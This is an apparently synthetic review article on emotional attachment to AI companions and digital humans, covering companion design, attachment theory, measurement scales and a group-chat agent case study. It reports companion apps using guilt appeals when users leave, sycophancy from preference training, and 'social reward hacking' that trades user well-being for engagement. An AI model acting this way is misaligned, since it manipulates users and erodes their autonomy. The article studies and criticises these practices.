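# Emotional Attachment to AI Companions and Digital Humans, and the Rules Proposed for Them

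## What AI companions and digital humans are, and what attachment means

An AI companion is an AI agent designed or used for continuing emotional or social interaction rather than for tasks. Most companions now run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible next word, allowing it to hold a conversation. People talk to companions as friends, partners or confidants, and some grow attached to them. Psychologists have taken an interest in these bonds, as have lawmakers in California and China since 2025.

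*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) separates two kinds of companion covered by the definition. Dedicated services such as Replika and Character.AI offer an agent for this role. Users also turn general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude into companions by giving the model a character and a memory and keeping the relationship going. In practice, the distinction between companion and assistant is not sharp. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places chatbots along a spectrum and notes that people often use them in ways that don't match what the companies advertise.

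Researchers define AI companionship differently, which affects whom they count. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked participants to choose their main reason for using chatbots from relationships, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. Someone who spends every evening on Character.AI but chooses "entertainment" isn't counted as a companionship user on that measure, though the study also used a language model to classify people's own descriptions of the relationship. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) defines companionship as a bond that person and machine coordinate, that develops over time, that has value for its own sake and that feels good. The last condition is a problem for anyone worried about harm, because it excludes bonds that make the user miserable.

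"Digital human" has two meanings. Animators, advertisers and game studios use it for a computer-rendered human figure, which may read out a script or copy an actor's movements and need not be able to converse. In discussions of attachment, it means an AI agent with a human-like identity (a name, a personality, often a face or voice) that users treat as a social partner. This second meaning includes a text-only account with a name, a job and a sense of humour, but excludes a flawlessly rendered newsreader that nobody talks to. Most AI companions are digital humans in this sense, but a digital human in a group chat may not be any one person's companion.

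The simplest AI companions use only text chat. Many services add a voice, and an avatar adds a body on a screen. Elon Musk's company xAI sells one such avatar, Ani, by subscription in its Grok app. *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), from the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, describes Ani as a sexualised cartoon figure in the style of Japanese dating simulators. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists other features: Replika users can project their companion into the room through augmented reality, Kindroid users can create a circle of characters, and Nika AI writes a diary entry about the companion's supposed feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. Some companions are physical robots, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO and the robotic seal PARO, which is designed for older people and people with dementia.

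An agent can also be built into a social network or have its own account in a group chat. Banks counts Grok on X, My AI on Snapchat and Meta AI on Facebook as AI companions. People may come across such an agent without looking for one, and several people may talk to it at once.

### From ELIZA to the products of 2026

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist by matching the user's words against simple rules and turning them back as questions. *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (Figueroa-Torres, 2024) describes an exchange in which a user typed "Men are all alike" and ELIZA replied "In what way?" The program had no concept of men or likeness, yet some users believed it understood them, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Their reactions turned Weizenbaum into a strong critic of artificial intelligence.

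Later programs had more personality but little more understanding. PARRY (1972) simulated a patient with schizophrenia, and Michael Mauldin's Chatterbot (1994), which gave chatbots their name, talked with the players of an online game. Some toys engaged people without any conversation. Owners of the Tamagotchi (1996), a digital pet on a keyring, had to care for it throughout the day, and buyers of AIBO (1999), a robot that behaved somewhat like a dog, grew fond of it.

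Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 with long-term emotional connection as its main design goal, which arguably makes it the first large AI companion in today's sense. Replika followed in 2017, with a character that users could shape into a friend, mentor, sibling or lover. By then machine learning had begun to replace hand-written rules, so chatbots could compose replies from patterns in earlier text. Large language models took this much further, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companions could hold open-ended conversations on any subject. Character.AI, whose app came out in 2023, let users talk to characters that other users had written.

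Figueroa-Torres objects to telling the history of chatbots as a series of technical advances, because chatbots exist in the laboratory, the market and private life at the same time. ELIZA supports this objection, since people felt intimacy with this first and crudest of chatbots long before anyone had a product to sell.

At the end of 2026 the market is large and unstable. Character.AI, once its leading name, filed for bankruptcy in October and has a buyer for its platform, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had more than 30 million monthly users in July, according to commercial rankings of apps outside China collected in *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), from the portal 中华网. PolyBuzz and Saylo also rank high there, and zeta and Dootchi are growing fast. Replika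 and Kindroid remain in use, and Ani is the best-known avatar. ChatGPT had a billion monthly users in the same rankings, so if 3% of them treated it as a companion, that would be about as many people as use Talkie.

### How developers build a companion and earn money from it

A companion is an ordinary language model with software around it. Developers begin by writing a persona, which sets out the agent's name, history, manner of speaking and what it calls the user. The software places these instructions before every conversation. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software also saves notes on past conversations and inserts those that seem relevant beside the persona. A companion can ask how a job interview went because the software has sent the model a note about the interview along with the user's greeting.

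What goes into the notes varies between projects. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants that share much of the same machinery. The assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the model's guesses. The companion Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, including emotional triggers, and Psycheros keeps moments for their emotional tone. A mistaken impression of someone's character can therefore be recorded as fact, and the user cannot tell from a familiar remark whether it rests on something they said or on an inference. The difference between companions and assistants is not strict, since the companion N.E.K.O records users' corrections and the assistant Sentient keeps facts about health and relationships. One memory component, Ombre Brain, lets memories fade instead of deleting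 them, according to a score for importance and emotional intensity, so a moment the user would rather lose may persist because it was painful.

Training shapes how a companion replies. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. A company can do something similar with ratings from its own users. People tend to like agreement, so one result is sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* attributes this habit to chatbots generally, not just companions. Companies publish little about how far they train companions on what keeps users talking.

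Companion programs can also message users unprompted. A timer, which developers call a heartbeat, runs the model while the user is away, and the model's output determines whether a message is sent. In the companion add-on dylan-heartbeat, the model's text goes straight to the user's phone unless the model produces an explicit marker for doing nothing. Miru's developers wrote in its prompt that silence may signal restraint and a long absence may signal coldness, and the app treats a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. N.E.K.O, by contrast, pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Assistants also send unprompted messages, but these are about reminders and unfinished tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, whereas declining a "thinking of you" message may feel like a rebuff. This is their interpretation of the code, as they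 did not run the programs. They also left out commercial services, whose code outsiders cannot inspect, so their findings show what designs exist but not what Replika or Talkie does.

Most of the money comes from subscriptions. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that essentially all consumer AI revenue comes from subscriptions or usage charges, and that only 4.5% of US consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. These figures cover consumer AI as a whole, and the new edition of her ranking excludes products designed mainly for sexual content, so they are only a rough guide to companion apps. Some companion apps also earn money from advertising. Dootchi, for example, offers a free basic service with advertisements and sells several subscription tiers. Ruchica S (2026), in *Always There. Yours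 for a Subscription*, describes Indian services that compete by offering conversation in Hindi and lower prices.

Companies also pay for the computing power behind every reply. Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month with about 12 million users, according to a Reuters report cited in *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？* (2026), from the Chinese trade site DoNews. EVE, a 3D companion whose makers had raised more than $30 million, had to suspend service the day after its public test began in April 2026 because it ran short of capacity. Companies that charge subscriptions have a reason to want users to become attached, since they earn money only while users stay, but under a flat fee the most devoted users are also the most expensive to serve.

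### Attachment and parasocial relationships

In everyday speech, attachment means any fondness, but psychology uses the word in a narrower sense that comes from the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby (1907–1990). Bowlby wanted to explain why infants separated from their parents cry, cling and search so frantically. He noticed that many other mammals do the same, and argued that infants who stayed close to a protector were more likely to survive. Psychoanalysts of the time saw the behaviour as an immature defence against emotional pain. Fraley and Shaver (2000), in *Adult Romantic Attachment*, compare the attachment system to a thermostat set to maintain closeness. While the caregiver seems near and responsive, the child plays and explores. When the child perceives a threat or a separation, the child becomes more anxious and looks, calls or clings until contact returns.

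On this account, an attachment bond has four features. The person seeks to be near the other (proximity seeking), turns to them when frightened or ill (safe haven), gains from them the confidence to go and do other things (secure base), and suffers when separated from them (separation distress). These criteria are stricter than fondness or frequent use. Someone who chats with a companion every night for amusement, and doesn't mind when the service is down, shows one feature at most. A child who frets over a hungry Tamagotchi may be showing caregiving, which attachment theorists treat as a separate system from attachment, even though adult couples combine the two. The claim that AI companions are unusually strong attachment objects therefore needs evidence of all four features.

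Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth studied how children differ in attachment using her "strange situation" procedure, in which a parent leaves a twelve-month-old in a laboratory room and then comes back. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, typically about 60% of children become upset, seek the parent on reunion and calm down easily (secure). Up to 20% become extremely distressed and are hard to soothe (anxious-resistant). About 20% show little distress and avoid the parent (avoidant), although their heart rate and stress hormones suggest that the separation distresses them too.

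Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied attachment theory to adult love in 1987. They asked adults which of three short paragraphs best described them in close relationships, and the adults divided among the three types in roughly the same proportions as Ainsworth's infants. In 1998 Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Shaver analysed how people's answers to many such statements cluster, and found two underlying dimensions. Attachment anxiety is worry about whether the other person is available and will stay. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with depending on others or opening up to them. A secure adult scores low on both. Most studies now use questionnaires that score people on these two dimensions instead of sorting them into three types.

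These scores describe a person's general attachment style, not a particular bond. A Replika user who scores high on anxiety may or may not be attached to Replika. The Illinois overview reports correlations of only about 0.20 to 0.50 between how secure people feel with a parent and with a romantic partner, so style in one relationship weakly predicts style in another. An unpublished twenty-year study found an even weaker correlation, 0.17, between security at age one and security in adult romantic relationships.

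Another tradition starts from television and the idea of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person exists, such as a viewer's friendship with a newsreader or a fan's love for a singer. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, and researchers often extend it to AI companions because they think nobody returns the user's feeling. Banks rejects the label because the person and the machine respond to each other, and argues that the relationship is not synthetic even though one partner is. Banks seems right about the exchange, since a companion with stored notes can ask after a user's mother and a newsreader cannot do this for a viewer. But many people who call the bond one-sided mean that nothing in the machine cares about the answer, and the exchange does not settle whether that is true.

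### What each kind of study can answer

To test whether companions make people less lonely, researchers can run a randomised experiment, assigning some people by chance to talk to a companion for a few weeks and the rest to do something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so if the experiment is large enough, a difference in loneliness at the end is an effect of the assignment. The result applies to those participants over that period, and is a poorer guide to people who sought out a companion and kept it for two years. Researchers also cannot ethically assign anyone to a use that they expect to do serious harm.

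In an observational study, researchers measure what people do without assigning them to groups. A cross-sectional survey, taken at one moment, might find that heavy users are lonelier than others. It cannot show whether the companion made them lonely, loneliness led them to the companion, or something else, such as a divorce, caused both. Following the same people for months shows which change came first, but a divorce could still explain both. *The Rise of AI Companions* combines its survey with records of actual use, which correct for faulty memory but do not establish cause.

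Interviews are also observational, but they are suited to learning what a bond is like for the person in it. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had all built or modified their own companions, nine of whom called theirs a romantic partner. Their accounts are detailed, but they can't show how common any of these experiences are among companion users.

A case report describes in detail what happened to one person or a few people. It can establish which events occurred and in what order, and it can reveal a rare danger that an average would hide. With no comparison group, it cannot show how common an event is or whether it would have happened without the companion. Court filings have the same weakness, and one party to a dispute chooses what goes into them.

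## Theories of how people become attached to AI agents

In the oldest theory, from the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, whatever they believe about the machine. Their explanation was that only living creatures behaved socially for nearly all of human evolution, so the brain has no separate way of handling a machine that gives praise or asks a question. Researchers call this theory Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. It differs from anthropomorphism, which Reeves and Nass took to involve a conscious belief that the machine has human traits.

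In 1994 Nass and colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually judge a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when a stranger does. A computer taught students 20 facts about American life, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated its performance on that same computer, and ten on an identical one in the next room. The first group gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10 and the second 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7.

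Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, and that the effect may also fade for chatbots and robots. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a study of a desktop computer. The original experimenters deliberately removed social cues, so the machine never said "I" or used the student's name, whereas companions regularly do both. Heyselaar also points out that people now expect computers to share data, so the participants in the next room may have been polite too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* assumes that CASA still holds for language models, because they are new and their social cues are richer, but this has not yet been shown.

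Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, take two conditions for the reflex from this research: a technology must give social cues, and it must seem to be the source of the messages rather than a channel for them. The second condition helps to explain why people in Britain can spend almost five hours a day on their phones without treating the phone as a friend. But even a robust reflex would not explain attachment. If any talkative machine sets it off, the theory does not explain why attached users prefer their own companion to others.

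Nicholas Epley's theory of anthropomorphism explains differences between people better than the theory of Reeves and Nass, who expected everybody to respond socially. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Epley's theory holds that people read human traits into a thing when they have human traits in mind to apply, when they need to deal with the thing effectively, and when they lack close ties to other people. Lonely people should therefore respond most socially.

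### The parasocial account and its repairs

The parasocial account explains attachment to a particular character, since viewers grow fond of one newsreader rather than newsreaders in general. But Banks objects that an AI companion replies to its user. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) similarly objects that parasocial questionnaires assume a one-way relationship, while teenagers often experience a companion as responsive.

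Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, define a person's attachment to an AI as one-way but formed through direct interaction, which places it between a fan's love for a singer and a friendship. *AI-RP* (2026) emphasizes the conversation itself. It proposes that a chatbot's features shape how users see it, that these perceptions guide how they communicate with it, and that this communication produces attachment. Social penetration theory, an older theory of human friendship, offers a reason for this effect. It holds that people grow closer as they reveal more about themselves, and that the closeness leads them to reveal still more. Users often tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, so on this theory the bond could deepen quickly.

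Hwang and colleagues followed 110 companion users who also talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the users saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their ratings of it moved closer to those they had given their companions. Because the chatbot had no special persona, its design is unlikely to explain the change. It is more likely that users carry expectations from one agent to the next. It is also possible that people who rate one chatbot generously rate any chatbot generously once they know it.

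### Hyper attachment and the urge to give care

Attachment theory makes a narrower prediction about who will bond with a companion. Xie and Pentina applied it to interviews with 14 Replika users in 2022. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), they found that people who are distressed and short of human company become attached when they feel that the replies offer support, encouragement and security. Because the interviews were with people who kept using Replika, they cannot show how many lonely people tried it without becoming attached.

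In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026), a consumer psychologist at Harvard Business School, argues that users show all four features of an attachment bond, and that companions are "hyper attachment objects", which draw out unusually strong attachment behaviour. A companion responds to what the user has just written (reciprocity), seems to understand how the user feels (perceived empathy), affirms those feelings (validation), rarely criticises (non-judgment) and is there at any hour (constant availability). Other attachment figures have only some of these properties. For example, a celebrity rarely writes back, a pet can't follow an account of a bad day at work, and a husband may be tired or disagree.

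De Freitas compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people in a table that adds two properties, apparent sentience and the power to elicit care. Only companions have all seven properties. However, the table reflects De Freitas's own judgement, and having more of the properties does not always mean a stronger bond. In surveys by De Freitas and colleagues, active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about. But they expected to mourn a pet even more, although pets have fewer of the properties. "Hyper" therefore seems right when companions are compared with apps, brands and cars, but nobody has shown that it is right when they are compared with pets.

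The second mechanism in De Freitas's theory is the capture of the caregiving system, which moves people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. Users turn to a companion for comfort when they are upset, but they also want to comfort it when it seems upset. If an app answers "goodnight" with a message about how lonely the night will be, a user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and also seems to desert someone in need, which makes leaving harder. An audit by De Freitas's team found that most of the companion apps it examined used guilt appeals and similar tactics when users said goodbye.

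Tamagotchi owners in 1996 felt drawn to care for a needy machine, but the toy could not comfort them in return. AI companions can both ask for care and give comfort, although pets and children do too, according to De Freitas's table. AI companions are unusual in that a company can decide when they ask for care, and it has a commercial reason to make them ask when the user tries to leave.

Caregiving could also explain why some users might withdraw from other people. De Freitas suggests that users give the companion the care that friends and family would have received, whereas researchers usually suppose that it meets users' need for company or offers an escape from people's unpredictability. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially open to caring for a companion because they have fewer others to look after. Adolescents may be too, because their social sensitivity develops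 ahead of their impulse control.

Two predictions follow. First, if experimenters strengthen users' attachment, for example by personalising the companion, its pleas should keep those users talking longer. Second, among users who seek equal comfort from a companion, those who feel more guilt and responsibility towards it should withdraw more from people. De Freitas reports no test of either prediction. If the second proved false, guilt appeals would still be a real sales tactic, but there would no longer be reason to think that caregiving draws users away from their friends.

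### Attachment in stages

De Freitas explains why people feel strongly drawn to AI companions but says less about how attachment develops. Two recent models each divide that development into three stages. *From Para-social Interaction to Attachment* (Wu, Geng and Zhou, 2025) describes how the relationship moves from instrumental use through quasi-social interaction to emotional attachment. Shu and colleagues focus on the user, who forms an expectation, evaluates the experience, and then develops a lasting view of the AI and of themselves. A hypothetical user shows how the models fit together.

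Nadia has moved to Hamburg and downloads a companion app to practise German. She is at the stage Shu and colleagues call functional expectation, when a user judges whether the AI can meet a need. The app's friendly avatar raises her hopes, and her memory of a useless customer-service bot lowers them. Wu and colleagues call this instrumental use, which involves hardly any feeling.

One night, after a patient has shouted at her, Nadia writes about it in halting German. The companion replies warmly and asks what happened next. In the emotional evaluation stage, she compares how the exchange felt with what she had expected. According to the model, she would have drifted away if the reply had been a list of tips on workplace stress. People who can say clearly what they need also tend to get more satisfying replies. Over the following weeks, she gives the companion a name and asks about its day,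 though she knows it is software. Wu and colleagues would call this quasi-social interaction.

By spring Nadia no longer wonders whether to write. She has formed what Bowlby called an internal working model, a settled expectation about how another will respond and whether she deserves care. She expects the companion to be kind, and she now sees herself as someone who can put her troubles into words. Shu and colleagues call this stage establishing representations. It influences the first stage, so if Nadia tries a rival app she will begin with higher hopes, much like Hwang's participants, whose own companions shaped how they saw a generic chatbot.

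In the final phase of the other model, Nadia relies on the companion deeply and becomes anxious when she can't reach it. Wu and colleagues compare it to a transitional object, the psychoanalytic term for a blanket or toy that comforts a small child when a parent is away. They include deep dependence in their description of attachment, whereas Shu and colleagues treat excessive reliance as a risk of attachment. If Nadia writes to her companion after hard shifts but sleeps well and sees her friends, she could be attached according to Shu and colleagues' model but not Wu and colleagues'. Neither model accounts for the guilt she might feel if the app complained of being left alone.

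Wu and colleagues also propose factors that may speed up attachment. Some concern the user, such as loneliness and reasons for using AI, and others concern the AI, such as how human, independent and responsive it seems. They add that a private conversation lets users stop keeping up the image they present to others.

There is little evidence for a fixed order of stages. Shu and colleagues say their model lacks direct empirical support, and Wu and colleagues complain that most research in the field examines users only once. Heyselaar cites an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. Under a stage model, this result could be explained by saying that those users failed the emotional evaluation, but the same kind of explanation could fit any result. A testable model must predict beforehand who will leave.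 The two paths that Wu and colleagues describe would allow such predictions if researchers measured people's loneliness first and then randomly assigned them to a more or less responsive companion.

### Measuring attachment to AI

In *Using Attachment Theory to Conceptualize and Measure the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), a measure based on attachment theory. They did so in three studies of Chinese adults, whose average age was about 24.

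In their first study, Yang and Oshio asked 56 people whether AI was among those they turned to for various purposes. They report that 77% used it as a safe haven, but that figure comes mostly from the 75% who would count on it for advice. Only 20% wanted it with them when upset, which is closer to what Bowlby meant by a safe haven. They also report that 75% used it as a secure base, which must be an error. Nine people said yes to one of the two relevant questions and 22 to the other, so at most 31 of the 56 (55%) said yes to either.

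Yang and Oshio adapted statements for the scale from questionnaires about partners and pets and wrote some new ones. In the second study, 63 people rated 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Yang and Oshio used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, and kept seven statements. Four measure attachment anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." Three measure attachment avoidance, such as "I prefer not to show AI how I feel deep down." They dropped a statement about worrying about becoming dependent on AI.

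They checked the scale on 242 more people. The answers fitted the two dimensions well, and scores on each correlated at 0.69 with scores a month later, so they are fairly stable. The links to other measures were weaker:

| What Yang and Oshio compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anxiety towards AI and self-esteem | −0.24 |
| Anxiety towards AI and anxiety towards people | 0.17 |
| Anxiety towards AI and frequency of AI use | −0.03 |
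| Avoidance towards AI and a favourable attitude to AI | −0.19 |
| Avoidance towards AI and frequency of AI use | −0.18 |
| Avoidance towards AI and avoidance towards people | 0.00 |

Yang and Oshio expected anxious users to turn to AI more often, but found that they did not. Their figures also provide little evidence that people simply transfer their attachment style from human relationships to AI. People who are emotionally distant with a partner are no more likely than others to be distant with ChatGPT.

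The average score was 2.26 for anxiety and 3.95 for avoidance, so the typical participant did not long for affection from AI and was lukewarm about confiding in it. This is unsurprising, since the researchers recruited people who used AI, not people who had an AI companion. More fundamentally, the scale measures how someone relates to AI and doesn't show whether they have a bond with it. Low scores on both dimensions indicate security in a human relationship, but someone who feels nothing for ChatGPT and doesn't mind talking to it could also score low on both. The researchers have validated only the Chinese version and provide the English wording just for information.

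A newer questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, comes closer to measuring the bond itself. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) reports that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it in five studies of 1,259 people. Its 15 items cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Lonelier people scored higher on using AI in place of human contact, but not on attachment overall. This fits poorly with theories that loneliness is the main reason people become attached, though the correlation would also be weaker if some people's companions had already relieved their loneliness.

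### When a companion shapes what its user wants

Questionnaires and the ratings that companies use to improve their products both depend on the user's own judgement, which Kirk and colleagues worry a companion can alter. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers usually specify or demonstrate a goal, then collect feedback on how well the system meets it. This approach assumes that the person's goals are stable and independent of the system, which is no longer true in a long relationship. Nadia, for example, wanted to learn German. Suppose that after six months she mainly wants to be understood without effort, and rates the companion highly because it understands her better than her colleagues do. Her rating is sincere, but the companion helped create the standard she is applying.

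Kirk and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", which would mean judging an AI system by its influence on the user's psychology over time as well as by its replies. Their main concern is social reward hacking. In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well in a way nobody intended, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion does this socially if its warmth or flattery leads to longer conversations and better ratings but harms the user's well-being. Ordinary sycophancy could cause this without anyone planning it, and neither the company nor the user may notice the change.

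Memory and personalisation make the problem more pressing. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people see an exchange as a relationship when each side's actions affect the other, when no substitute would do, and when past conversations shape later ones. A companion that stores notes on its user meets these conditions much better than a chatbot that starts afresh each time. The features that make Nadia's companion hard to replace also give it more opportunity to influence her.

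Friends also change what we want, and we don't call that hacking. Kirk and colleagues accept that some influence is good, and they look to psychological research on basic needs for a standard to judge it by. People need to feel competent, to make their own choices, and to feel connected to others. Each need brings a dilemma. A companion can give comfort now or encourage something harder that would help later. It can assist with decisions until the user can't tell whose decisions they are. It can ease loneliness while making ordinary friends seem like hard work because they disagree and cancel plans.

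Considering these needs helps, but it doesn't settle which changes are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues want users to be able to spot patterns they would reject on reflection, though a trusted companion can influence that reflection. They admit that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence in practice. A partial remedy is to record what people want before they start using a companion, and to track things that don't depend on their opinion of it, such as sleep and time spent with friends. Nadia may still prefer her new life, but she and the researchers could see what she had given up for it.

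### Whether the bond is really attachment

Some of the strongest doubts about calling people's bonds with AI attachment come from researchers who use attachment theory. In Bowlby's theory, an attachment figure is someone stronger and wiser who protects the child. Yang and Oshio warn that it may be hasty to speak of attachment to AI, because a chatbot cannot hug anyone or choose to leave, and fear of being left is central to attachment anxiety. Shu and colleagues add that the feeling is one-sided.

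People can become attached without being cared for in return, as children do to parents who neglect them. Kirk and colleagues argue similarly that a relationship with an AI matters because the user perceives it as a relationship, whether or not the AI feels anything. AI companions are also less permanent than Yang and Oshio assume. A companion may be unable to leave its user, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* points out that the company running it can change its personality or close the service, and users have grieved when this happened.

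This reply shows that a user can be attached to a companion, but it doesn't address whether a companion can do an attachment figure's job. Nadia may feel safe when she writes to her companion during a medical emergency, but that feeling helps her only if somebody calls an ambulance.

Users may instead have merely formed a habit and dislike having it interrupted. Habit would explain daily use and irritation when the service is down. It fits less well with the survey in which Replika users expected to be no more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing other favourite things, but expected to mourn it much as they would a pet. However, these users were predicting their feelings, and such predictions can be wrong. Lakhan proposes a better test. Someone who depends on AI for practical help should accept an equally capable replacement, whereas someone attached to a particular companion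 should not. Researchers could offer users a familiar or an unfamiliar persona, match the two for ability and memory, and see whether users still feel a loss.

Others explain the attachment as fantasy. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* suggests that users project emotional needs onto the AI and treat its responsiveness as a real presence, setting aside their knowledge that it isn't human. Many users don't seem to be confused, however. The participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had sentience or rights. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Fantasy may well be part of such bonds, as it is part of many human romances, but it does not rule out attachment. A reader can adore a character in a novel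 without expecting the character to respond to her.

The four features of an attachment bond are a fairer test of attachment than whether the partner is real. There is reasonably good evidence that some Replika users seek closeness to the companion, turn to it in distress and suffer when they lose it. The evidence is weakest for the fourth feature, the secure base, as De Freitas concedes. De Freitas points to students who felt more connected to their university after six weeks with a wellness app, and to teenagers who practise social skills on companions. Both may be benefits, but neither shows that people venture further because they have a companion to return to. Ainsworth could watch a child explore a strange room with and without the parent. De Freitas cites no equivalent experiment, which would test whether users take on things they find daunting, such as a party full of strangers, more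 readily when they know they can reach their companion afterwards.

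## Digital humans in chat groups and social networks

The theories so far mostly describe one person talking to one agent in private. In a chat group, other people can watch, join in or object, and most of them meet an agent that somebody else invited.

*Social Intimacy and Skewed Love* (Zhang, Xiang and Yin, 2023) is an early study of attachment to a digital human in chat groups. The researchers built the agent for social software, placed it in groups, and studied its users through a questionnaire, case analysis and observation of the online community. Users' attachment type correlated with how attached they became to the agent, and people who depended heavily on the network were more likely to seek attachment with the agent. Zhang and colleagues interpret the bond as a "skewed" projection of desire.

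The link with attachment type is interesting because Yang and Oshio found hardly any relation between people's style in human relationships and how they relate to AI in general. Perhaps style matters more when people are dealing with a particular character. The link with network dependence is harder to interpret, because people who spend all day in chat groups also meet the agent more often, and that exposure alone could produce the correlation. Calling the desire "skewed" goes further than either finding, since it assumes that the desire has a proper object, which no questionnaire can establish.

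A study of one agent in a few chat groups can show that people become attached to it outside private chats, but not what the group contributes, because the same persona might have attracted the same people in private. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to meet the agent alone and others to meet it in a group.

### An assistant among friends

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes such an agent from its builder's point of view. Leonardo Borges, who runs a software company in Sydney, built an agent named Liv in February 2026, then added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with 15 to 20 of his friends. Liv runs on Anthropic's model Claude, has its own phone number, and can read Borges's calendar, book restaurants and make phone calls. Borges meant it as an assistant, so it is a digital human but not an AI companion. The study draws on about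 16,000 messages, some sent before Liv joined, and on written answers from twelve friends.

Several friends soon treated Liv as a member of the group. One posted a photo of her baby and was hurt that Liv didn't react. After a service outage, another wrote to Liv, "just checking you're okay", and later explained that they would never do this for an app. When Borges began to discuss how Liv worked, a third told him, "you're ruining the magic." Another friend insisted that Liv was "still a bot" but agreed that it was "one of us", and expected the group to notice if it disappeared.

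In private, Borges thought of Liv as his assistant, but watching his friends talk to it, test it and joke with it made it feel more real to him than any technical ability had. The theories in the previous section don't account for the cues people take from one another.

Borges and Gill argue that six "identity markers" together lead people to see a tool as an entity: a name, an avatar, a place among the user's phone contacts, a personality modelled on a particular person, membership of groups, and lasting memory. They say that the model's capability doesn't matter, and point out that Borges had used ChatGPT and Claude daily for years without feeling anything similar. But their comparisons don't hold capability constant. When Borges wanted a new name for his newsletter, Claude suggested some and got stuck checking whether the web addresses were available, while Liv checked them and bought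 one. They count this as a difference in identity because the underlying model was the same, but for the user it is a difference in what the agent can do.

The theory also gives special weight to markers outside the chat window, such as the phone number and the group membership. Borges and Gill concede that the theory would be much weaker if people spoke in the same way about agents that lacked these two. Their own best example is close to such a case. Thousands of people mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it, though it was not a contact in anyone's phone or a member of their group chats. Such markers may still speed up attachment, but people evidently don't need them to become attached.

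Borges built Liv and sells a subscription service based on it, so he has an interest in the results. He also coded all the data himself, and the twelve respondents are his friends. Anyone who disliked having Liv around could have left the group and so dropped out of the study. Borges and Gill disclose all of this. The sense of obligation they observed towards an agent in a group also appeared outside Borges's circle of friends, in a 2026 study by Johnson and colleagues of discussion groups that included an AI participant. One person in that study said, "I felt bad after we ignored her."

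Three of the twelve respondents later built their own agents, which the study calls "parasocial contagion". One named hers Balthazar, predicted that she would develop a toxic relationship with him, and later said that it would be hard to let him go. Another introduced her agent to her parents. A third described an agent she had owned for three days as someone she had known for a long time. These statements sound more like attachment than most of what the friends said about Liv. The friends wanted Liv's attention and worried about its welfare, which resembles the caregiving that De Freitas describes, but they showed little sign of going to Liv for comfort. The group may have mainly introduced people to agents, with closer bonds forming later in private. This is only a possibility, since it rests on three cases among the friends of an enthusiastic engineer.

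### House rules and private memories

Nobody in these groups had a settled idea of how to behave towards Liv. In one group, Borges asked each member for permission by name. In another, the first response was "who da fuck is Liv?" Some friends set up a group solely to break the agent. In a single session, one man made sexual demands, asked for Borges's bank details, and then praised Liv's work.

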